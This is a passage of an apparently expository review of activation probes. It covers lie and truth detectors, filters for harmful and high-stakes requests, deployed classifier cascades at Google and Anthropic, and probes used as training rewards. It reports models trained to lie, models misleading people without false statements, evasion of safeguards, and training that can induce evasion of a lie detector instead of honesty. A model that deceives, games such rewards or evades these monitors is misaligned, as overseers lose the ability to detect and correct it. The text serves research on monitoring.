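A new topic is a mild change, since the statements on five of the six topics were produced the same way. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 statements that OPT had written itself and that three people had checked. On these, accuracy at the layer that had done best across topics fell from 71% to 60%. Part of the problem was the threshold, as the probes classified about 70% of the statements as true when only 49% were. At another layer, the AUROC was 0.76 but the accuracy was only 64%. Choosing a new threshold on 30% of the statements raised that layer's accuracy on the rest to 71%. A probe can therefore lose accuracy on new data while still ranking examples fairly well, and a few dozen labelled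 examples can restore some of that accuracy.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, made a smaller change that reduced accuracy much more. They rebuilt the probe on LLaMA-30B and got similar accuracy across topics. They then negated some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

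| Test statements | Negations in training | Last layer (%) | Fourth from last (%) | Eighth from last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | None | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | About companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | None | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | None | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | About facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

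A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a negated statement the same output as the original. Since the probes were right about 82% of the time on the plain facts, they would then have been right about 18% of the time on the negated ones. They were actually right 37% to 41% of the time, so they did respond to negation, but too weakly to reach even chance accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not much beyond it. That seems right for these probes. Their test on negated facts is less conclusive about whether the probes can be fixed, because only 550 of about 16,600 training statements contained the added negations. A probe could therefore fit nearly all of its training data without handling negation properly. Marks and Tegmark later found that directions learned from city statements and their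 negations had strong effects on truth labels, so a better mix of training data may help a lot.

Dropping the labels didn't help. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed Contrast-Consistent Search in 2022, a method that trains a probe on pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ without saying which is true. It minimizes the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where p is the probe's output. The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second when one of them is near 0. A truth probe would satisfy both, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly did the latter. At the last layer, they gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, with an accuracy of 55%.

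Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation and rescaling, and Levinstein and Herrmann did the same. But equalizing the averages keeps only linear probes from detecting negation, and the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer, which may explain why the precaution failed. The result also comes from one model tested on short sentences. Burns and colleagues often found accuracies above 80% on other models with longer texts, such as film reviews.

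Levinstein and Herrmann point out that better training data can't remove the restriction to settled facts. People most want a truth detector for statements whose truth isn't settled, such as "a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment." Researchers can't score a probe on these statements, so they can't directly test the transfer that matters most, from settled statements to unsettled ones.

### From false statements to lies

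A truth probe alone is not enough to detect lies, because a statement is a lie only if the speaker believes the opposite. The Alignment Forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* notes that studies commonly validate lie detectors on datasets closely related to the training data.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) studies deception that serves one of the model's goals, which is more worrying than a false answer to a trivia question. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. Kramár and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that probes can detect "latent deceptive intent". If deceptive answers tend to follow prompts that invite deception, a probe could separate them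 from honest answers by detecting the invitation rather than intent, and it would keep working on every dataset with the same pattern.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tests whether lie detectors work when the prompt doesn't ask the model to lie. Its researchers trained 13 reasoning models to lie and looked in the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Most of the deceptive test models that other researchers had trained did not meet this standard. The detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for lies, but every detector based on activations or token probabilities got sharply worse when the lying came from training.

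This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on these detectors for high-confidence claims about lying, because people worry most about models that lie without being asked. The reason for the drop is not fully clear. The probes may have been detecting the request to lie, or training a model to lie may have changed how its activations encode lying. Testing the same trained models with prompts that request lies would help distinguish these explanations.

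von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used role-play instead. They had three language models answer questions as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed the 8,916 answers. Of eight probes from earlier work, many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. If the false answers come from a persona and the true ones from an ordinary prompt, a probe can succeed by detecting the persona. With the same prompt for both, it can't.

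An actor who plays a conspiracy theorist says false things without lying. A lie detector might be right not to flag these statements, but a detector of falsehoods should flag them. Operators have to decide whether they want to detect lies or falsehoods before they can count a detector's errors.

Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies, covers several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it to train a separate probe for each of four models and then test the probes on three other kinds of lie. In the training data, a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. This separates lies from ignorance, but it also means that every lie in the training data follows an instruction to deceive. Only one of the four models has data for all three other kinds, so differences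 in probe results between kinds of lie could partly be due to differences between models.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when applied to a different kind of lie, particularly if the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Access to activations should help most in those cases. The failures suggest that the detectors often relied on cues a careful reader could have found in the text.

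Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A probe that labels such statements as true is correct. The operator's mistake is using a truth probe to detect deception, and better transfer to new kinds of data would not fix that.

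### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues report much better transfer. Their probe flags conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice or signs of danger on a building site. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, generated all the training data. When the researchers simply asked it for examples, a few words in the texts revealed the label, so they had it first invent varied situations and then write messages for each in different tones, styles and languages. They also used a classifier based on word counts to find and remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

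The test data came from six other datasets, five of them natural text, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probe reads layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Its most successful form on the development data learns how much weight to give each token:

s = Σ_i α_i (v·x_i), with α_i proportional to exp(q·x_i),

where x_i is the activation vector of token i, v scores how high the stakes seem at that token, and q decides how much the token counts. Training adjusts both v and q.

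The probes' mean AUROC over the test datasets was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models that McKenzie and colleagues had prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55%. In a set of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them high-stakes, that probe would catch 43 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe to screen conversations and a language model to check the uncertain ones.

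The filtering did not remove all of the training cues. The probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could also mislead it. In a message about a signal jammer for research, the word "jammer" got a high stakes score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and did not flag the message.

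The test was also easier than deployment in two ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to predict what GPT-4o would label as high stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. People agreed well with a sample of those labels, though, sometimes better than they agreed with each other. The researchers also discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as middling or labelled with low confidence, and real conversations include many such cases. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probe's average score, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model.

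### Harmful requests and their wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reached the opposite conclusion about probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on the last layer's activations at the last token, using harmless requests from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and harmful requests from one other dataset. On new requests from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The table gives the share of requests that the probes flagged as harmful, for the largest model in each of three families.

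| Probed model | Harmful training data | Dolly, harmless (%) | HarmBench, harmful (%) | AdvBench, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
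| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the low figures, as it did for the statements that OPT wrote. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in nine of their 14 combinations of model and training data, the probes flagged a larger share of the harmless requests in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. A probe that still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones would not do that at any threshold.

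A likely reason is that the datasets differ in form as well as harmfulness. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that learned to tell questions from commands would get almost everything right in training and then classify AdvBench's harmful commands as harmless. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases also mostly exceeded 95% accuracy within the training datasets, so a probe could do well there using only the wording of the prompts.

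Wang and colleagues then tried to identify the cues. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to between 0% and 17%. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

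The replacement test is good evidence that sentence structure matters, although some of the altered requests are odd. GPT-4o was instructed to choose similar-sounding words and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The rephrasing test is weaker evidence than it appears. These probes tend to label unfamiliar text harmless, as the low figures for HarmBench show, so they would probably have labelled the rephrased requests harmless even if structure had no effect. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would be more informative. If the probes labelled those harmless too, that would show that rephrasing can make them miss real harm.

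### Classifiers that read only the text

A word-count classifier can show how much of a probe's score the text alone explains, and several recent studies include such comparisons. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, compares its probes with classifiers that use short sequences of letters, short sequences of words, and 14 surface measurements such as sentence length and punctuation. It also trains a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the model processes them. It tests all of them on texts from sources that were not in the training data, so the comparison shows how both the probes and the text classifiers perform on new data.

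Word counts miss much of the information in a text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) therefore compares its probe with a strong text-embedding model at predicting later events in a story. The embedding model receives the same part of the story as the probed model, and the probe has to outperform two versions of it. According to the paper, doing so would show that the probe predicts better than those two baselines, but not that the text lacks the information.

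*Why2Speak* (2026) probes for a model's decision whether to intervene, before and after the model reasons in writing. Before the reasoning, the probes only modestly beat a word-based classifier, so the decision was mostly predictable from the prompt. After the reasoning, the probes did much better than the classifier. The paper infers that more information about the decision appears during the reasoning. That is reasonable, but the classifier uses only the prompt, and the written reasoning may state the decision openly. A classifier that also used the reasoning would show whether the activations add anything to the text.

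These comparisons are most useful on the shifted data. If a word-count classifier does well on the training source but fails on shifted data where the probe still works, the probe must have learned something beyond the words the classifier relied on. If both fail, as Wang and colleagues would predict, there is little reason to get access to the activations.

### Why the results disagree

The studies change different things between training and test, and they get their labels in different ways.

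| Study | What changes | How the researchers know the label |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | The topic | Reference tables and human checks |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Plain statements become negated ones | Reversal of the original label |
| von Klinski and colleagues | The model answers as a persona | Human review of the answers |
| *Did you lie?* | The lying comes from training, not a prompt | Evidence of the model's belief in its reasoning |
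| McKenzie and colleagues | Synthetic text becomes mostly natural text | Ratings by GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | Both classes come from new datasets | The dataset each request belongs to |

The size of a change in the data doesn't predict very well whether a probe will still work. Moving from GPT-4o's synthetic text to real medical notes changes far more of the text than adding "not" to a sentence. The result seems to depend on whether the change breaks the link between the label and the cue the probe relies on. Negation reverses the label but leaves nearly every word in place, so it breaks almost any cue based on familiar combinations of words. Medical notes may still contain many of the words that mark high stakes in synthetic text, and a probe can keep using them.

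The two probes that flag requests also differ in their training data. McKenzie and colleagues had one language model write both classes, then removed examples with obvious cues. Wang and colleagues took each class from a different dataset, so any difference between the datasets could serve as a cue. Oldfield and colleagues avoid that problem by taking harmful and harmless prompts from a single benchmark, WildGuardMix, which includes many adversarial prompts. But their main test set comes from the same benchmark, so its results don't show whether their classifier would work on other kinds of data.

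The training data may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ. McKenzie and colleagues measured AUROC, and their better probes read every token. In the same tests, probes that read only the last token, as Wang and colleagues' did, were consistently poor. Wang and colleagues tried earlier layers and other classifiers, and neither solved the problem. They did not vary the training data in a way that would show whether it was the main cause. One way to check would be to train McKenzie and colleagues' probe on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions and test it on AdvBench. If that probe also failed, the training data would be the main cause.

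### What a failed transfer leaves open

If a probe's AUROC falls to 0.5 on correctly labelled new data, the probe isn't suitable for detecting the property there, and it isn't reading a general signal for that property. We can conclude much less about the model from this failure. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on datasets where the probes failed, so the models could evidently make the distinction that the probes missed.

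Even that doesn't prove that the information was in the activations the probes read, because the question may have prompted a judgement that the model doesn't make when it only reads a request. Training a new probe on part of the new data is a more direct test. If the new probe does well on the rest and a text-only classifier doesn't, the activations contain usable information about the property there, and the old probe picked up something else or used the wrong direction. Researchers could then train a probe on both kinds of data and test it on a further kind to find out whether one direction can serve both.

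A probe also can't detect knowledge that the model doesn't have. Azaria and Mitchell's probe on the best layer of LLaMA-2-7B was 92% accurate on cities but only 69% accurate on chemical elements, and they suspect that the model had seen less text about chemistry. Testing only on facts that the model gets right when asked would show how much of the gap comes from the model not knowing the facts. Liars' Bench uses a similar condition when it labels lies.

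A probe can succeed on new data by relying on a surface cue that is also present there. Azaria and Mitchell's probe design passed a test on unseen topics, but Levinstein and Herrmann's rebuilt version failed on negations. Successful transfer rules out only the cues that would fail on the new data, so a researcher has to decide in advance which cues are plausible and choose data on which they would fail.

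## Probes in deployed systems

A company that runs a probe on its users' requests can't choose how those requests will differ from the training data. For example, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used short prompts to train probes that detect cyberattack requests, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. Their initial probe designs missed most of the attacks in prompts that long.

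Google now runs such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published error rates all come from offline tests, although some test prompts were taken from real user traffic, with personal details removed. Kramár and colleagues give no figures for the live system, such as how many requests it flags or how many of those flags are correct.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train on long prompts

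Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. A probe reuses the first model's activations, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

Training a probe on long prompts takes a lot of memory. If each token has a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers, one prompt of a million tokens fills about 8 gigabytes, so the activations for a whole training set don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. Including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The team therefore wanted a design they could train on short prompts and use on long ones.

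### Combining the tokens

Each of these probes computes a value for every token and then combines the values into one output. The values should be high where the text looks like part of an attack. The method of combining them matters most when the attack is a small part of a long prompt.

Suppose an attack has 50 tokens, each with a value of 10, and every other token in the prompt has a value of −1. The mean is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as if there were no attack.

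An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one, as McKenzie and colleagues' probe did. The version for Gemini first passes each token's activations through a small neural network and adds up several of these averages. An attention probe still needs little compute, because for each average it only keeps running totals of the weights and the weighted values, and updates both with each new token. But long prompts remain a problem. If every attack token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 attack tokens have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.8% in the long one, where the probe's output is −0.91.

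Taking the highest value in the prompt avoids this dilution, since extra tokens can't lower a maximum, but it makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million has a value above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of setting off the probe, and one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that calculates the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, one stray token with a value of 10 among nine ordinary tokens that average −1 gives an average of only 0.1, while ten attack tokens in a row, each with a value of 10, give 10 however long the prompt is.

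In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had used a similar compromise. They took the highest value of a moving average in which each new token counts for half and all earlier tokens together count for the other half.

### Results on short and long prompts

The table compares some of the probes with three Google language models prompted to classify each request. All figures are percentages. The weighted error combines results from nine test sets, including multi-turn conversations and harmless questions about security, and penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

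| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.58 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.01 | 0.2 | 13.42 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 9.40 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Windows in training, maximum in use | 0.5 | 8.12 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
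| Windows throughout (selected probe) | 0.7 | 8.58 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 9.98 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 11.37 | 0.2 | 55.41 | 3.71 |
| Maximum throughout | 0.3 | 15.31 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Mean linear probe | 1.05 | 13.69 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Moving average of a linear probe | 1.01 | 11.37 | 13.55 | 1.73 | 8.63 |

On long prompts, the mean linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks and the attention probe 87.88%, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. The moving average and the plain maximum also caught nearly all of the attacks but raised many more false alarms. On short prompts, the attention probe did about as well as the selected probe, so the developers could not have predicted its failure on long prompts from those results.

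In Kramár and colleagues' table, the probe that uses windows in training and a maximum at inference ranks ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but behind Flash and Pro. They write that this probe outperforms all the language models, but their more cautious statement, that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro, fits the results better.

The totals also don't follow from the stated weights. According to the paper, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, but the totals match the individual error rates only if it counts 25 times as much. With a factor of ten and the same thresholds, Flash would have a weighted error of about 3.1%, the probe with the disputed claim 3.6%, the attention probe also trained on long prompts 3.9%, Pro 4.1% and the selected probe 4.2%. Flash would still be best, but Pro would drop behind two probes. A ranking this sensitive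 to the weights is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers unless the weights reflect how bad each kind of mistake is for the operator.

Chance also affects the comparison. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. In simulated repeats of this process, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time, but it beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, only 51% of the time. Design mattered far more than starting point, but the team can't identify a single best design from this experiment.

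Windows also seem to help only when input length changes between training and testing. On academic datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the selected design.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Because attacks are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.7% can make most of a probe's flags wrong. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and the selected probe has the same error rates it had on short prompts, it catches about 91 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 7,000 of the others. Only about 1.3% of its flags are correct, so a service that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block legitimate users.

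A second classifier can remove most of these false alarms while processing only a small share of the traffic, about 7,100 prompts out of a million in this example. If the second classifier were Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its error rates on short prompts, and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would flag about 84 of the 91 attacks and only 21 of the 7,000 false alarms, so about four in five of its flags would be correct. The true figure would probably be lower, because Flash is more likely than average to flag a harmless prompt that the probe has flagged.

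### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues combine the probe and the language model in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe's output is s, the decision is

- harmless, if s ≤ τ₁
- whatever the language model decides, if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- harmful, if s ≥ τ₂.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which uses more compute. To find good thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of its range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per call saved. Some of these changes reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

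For this reason, a cascade can be both cheaper and more accurate than the language model alone. The team reports a lower error than Flash's at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade with the lowest error used Flash for 8% of prompts according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. The researchers picked this cascade by its results on the test data, which makes it look somewhat better than it is, and the confidence intervals of most of the cascades overlap. The cost saving is too large for these problems to explain away, but the improvement in accuracy may not be real.

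Prompts that score above τ₂ are flagged without a second check, so this upper threshold has to be very strict when attacks are rare. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, the false positive rate at τ₂ must be about 0.01% or lower for at least half of these flags to be correct.

A cascade doesn't need a second model. Oldfield and colleagues build one into a single probe, whose output is a polynomial in the activations z:

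s = w₀ + w·z + Σ_r λ_r (u_r·z)² + Σ_r μ_r (t_r·z)³ + …

The first two terms are a linear probe. The system calculates the squared terms only if the linear probe's result is uncertain, the cubed terms only if the result is still uncertain, and so on. Training also adds one power at a time and keeps the earlier weights fixed, so that the probe works wherever the calculation stops. The weakness of this design is that every stage uses the same activations, so no stage can recover information missing from them. A language model that reads the text again doesn't have this limitation.

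### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to check requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running the service, so in 2025 Cunningham and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts about biological weapons. Their moving-average probe did better than a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model, but worse than one that cost 9% as much. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as a separate model that cost 25% as much. Using either the probe or the retrained layer as a first stage, and the full-size model as the second, cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. These tests were offline, and the costs for the probe and the retrained layer were illustrative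 because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the request and the reply together while the model writes. Its linear probe uses activations from every layer but still needs little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

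Checking a reply as it appears makes training harder, because each label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations can start with the same harmless words and differ only later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared opening, though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore average the probe's values over the last 16 tokens, which gives z̄_t, and minimize

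L = Σ_t w_t CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_t′ exp(z̄_t′),

where CE is the cross-entropy, y is the label of the conversation and σ converts the average into a probability. A position where z̄ is 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one where it is −4. In a harmful conversation, the probe can thus call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognizes the harm later. In a harmless one, a single confident alarm dominates the loss. This is appropriate because one alarm is enough to interrupt a reply.

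In offline tests on about 7,000 conversations from people who had tried to get past the safeguards, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to the classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of both outputs, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Unlike Google's cascade, this system never flags anything on the probe's output alone.

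The table compares this system with three that had no probe. A serious weakness is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative cost | Live requests flagged (%) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038 | 0.0089 |
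| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.0051 |

The probe's clearest benefit is an eightfold reduction in compute compared with the cascade without a probe. The evidence that it improves protection is weak. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but at the previous system's rate they would have found one or none about half the time. Deliberate evasion is still an unsolved problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

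The figure of 0.050% comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues call the trial a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic's summary for a general audience, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it a deployment and describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But two of the systems without a probe flagged even less traffic, so the drop can't be attributed to the probe.

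The flag rate also gives little information about how many flags are correct. Out of a million requests, the probe passed on about 55,000 and the whole system flagged about 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier example, and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct. Measuring the real proportion, or the number of attacks that got through, requires labels for a sample of the traffic.

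Anthropic compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions" and says that internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than outputs. The compute overhead and flag rate are not evidence for either claim. The paper does report that the probe's outputs were less correlated with a separate classifier's outputs than two separate classifiers' outputs were with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a separate classifier works well, but a linear probe might disagree with a fine-tuned language model just because it is a different kind of classifier.

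### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove them before further processing. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, describes the system in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff of both companies. The probes classify each token separately because the system has to know which words to remove, so they don't need to combine results across tokens.

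The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one that answers the user. Rakuten has to run this extra model on every message, which loses part of the efficiency that Engels gives as one reason to use a probe. The developers still estimate that the probe costs 10 to 500 times less than using a larger language model, depending on which larger model is used.

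For privacy reasons, the team trained the probes only on synthetic messages but tested them on real ones before deployment. Probes that used features from a sparse autoencoder kept more of their recall (the share of personal data they found) on real messages than probes that used the activations directly. Kantamneni and colleagues had found little benefit from such features. The team suggests that the results may differ because of the larger change between training and test data, the Japanese text or the token-by-token task.

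DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned for the same job, matched the best probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when finding at least half of each item was enough. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for potential customers, nevertheless advertises "best-in-class recall". The research post gives a better reason to choose the probe, though it matters only if Rakuten needs several probes: once the extra model is running, Rakuten can add probes for other kinds of data with very little extra computation and without affecting the existing ones.

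The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted the same Llama model to do the task. Goodfire takes this as a sign that activations can contain information that prompting doesn't bring out. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, which may explain some of the gap. Neither page gives post-launch error rates.

### Probe readings in release decisions

Developers could also use probes to decide whether to release a model. In the system cards they publish to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, they could cite a probe reading as evidence about, for example, whether the model recognized that it was being tested. This diagnostic use would have practical consequences, and it needs evidence that a probe used to filter traffic doesn't need.

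A developer can't tell how often a model recognizes tests from a probe's flag rate without knowing the probe's error rates. Suppose the probe flags 10% of the test transcripts. If its false positive rate is 10%, the model may never have recognized a test. If its false positive rate is 1% and it misses 40% of real cases, the model recognized the test in (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%, of the transcripts.

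Security experts can estimate such rates for a cyberattack filter by reading and labelling prompts. Labelling whether a model recognized a test is much harder, because the transcript may not show it. Adding a language model as a second stage wouldn't solve this, since it would read the same transcript.

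## Probe scores as training signals

Training a model on a probe's predictions makes highly rated replies more common, so a mistake by the probe can affect everything the model writes later, rather than the one request it would affect in screening. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to a "correction" that is false. A monitor would have missed one error, but a reward of 0.9 makes the model more likely to write similar corrections. An error that was rare in the test data can then become common, so the probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong afterwards.

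Training can raise a probe's score without producing the behaviour the developers wanted. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label the replies that models learned people's preferences from. This could make the models honest, but honesty was "not guaranteed".

A probe can also assist training without setting the reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a probe on a model's internal states to predict the average reward for a prompt, while a separate verifier provides the reward. The training algorithm subtracts the prediction b from the reward, so it reinforces replies that did better than expected. If b doesn't depend on the reply y, its expected contribution to the update is b·E[∇ log π(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the model's probability of writing y in response to x. That expectation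 is zero because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. A bad prediction therefore makes training noisier but doesn't push the model in a wrong direction on average, as a bad reward can.

### Rewarding a model for repairing its mistakes

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to invent fewer facts and to repair the false claims it still made. They took their prompts from the collection Obeso and colleagues built for detecting invented entities.

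Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, produced the labels. It extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the rest lacked enough information or got conflicting verdicts. The researchers then asked Gemma to respond to the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of the responses. Only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim.

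With these labels, Prasad and colleagues trained four probes and used them in a loop:

1. The model being trained writes long answers to factual questions.
2. One probe finds the claims in each answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims with a probability of at least 0.7 go to the next step.
3. In a separate prompt, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
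4. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions. Each outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded, which becomes the reward.
5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same claim. If the average is 0.5, a reply with a reward of 0.9 becomes more likely and one with a reward of 0.1 becomes less likely.

An untrained copy of Gemma also checks the replies. Unreadable replies get a reward of −0.2 and vague ones get 0, whatever the probe's output. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers reduce the rewards for retractions to 65%, and lower them further when retractions exceed 40% of the replies.

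During training, the probes take as input the activations of the original Gemma, not those of the model being trained. The original model's weights never change, so the probe always gives the same output for the same text. After training, the researchers tried the reward probes on the trained model's activations. Choosing replies this way worked equally well, so a deployed system doesn't need to run both models.

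### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations when the trained model runs together with the probes. Whenever the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 replies. From the replies that take the most common action, the system selects the one with the highest reward-probe output and inserts it into the answer, and the model continues from there. The table shows the drop in false claims per answer, calculated from the published averages over three random seeds.

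| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without inserted replies | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with inserted replies | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting repaired claims as resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

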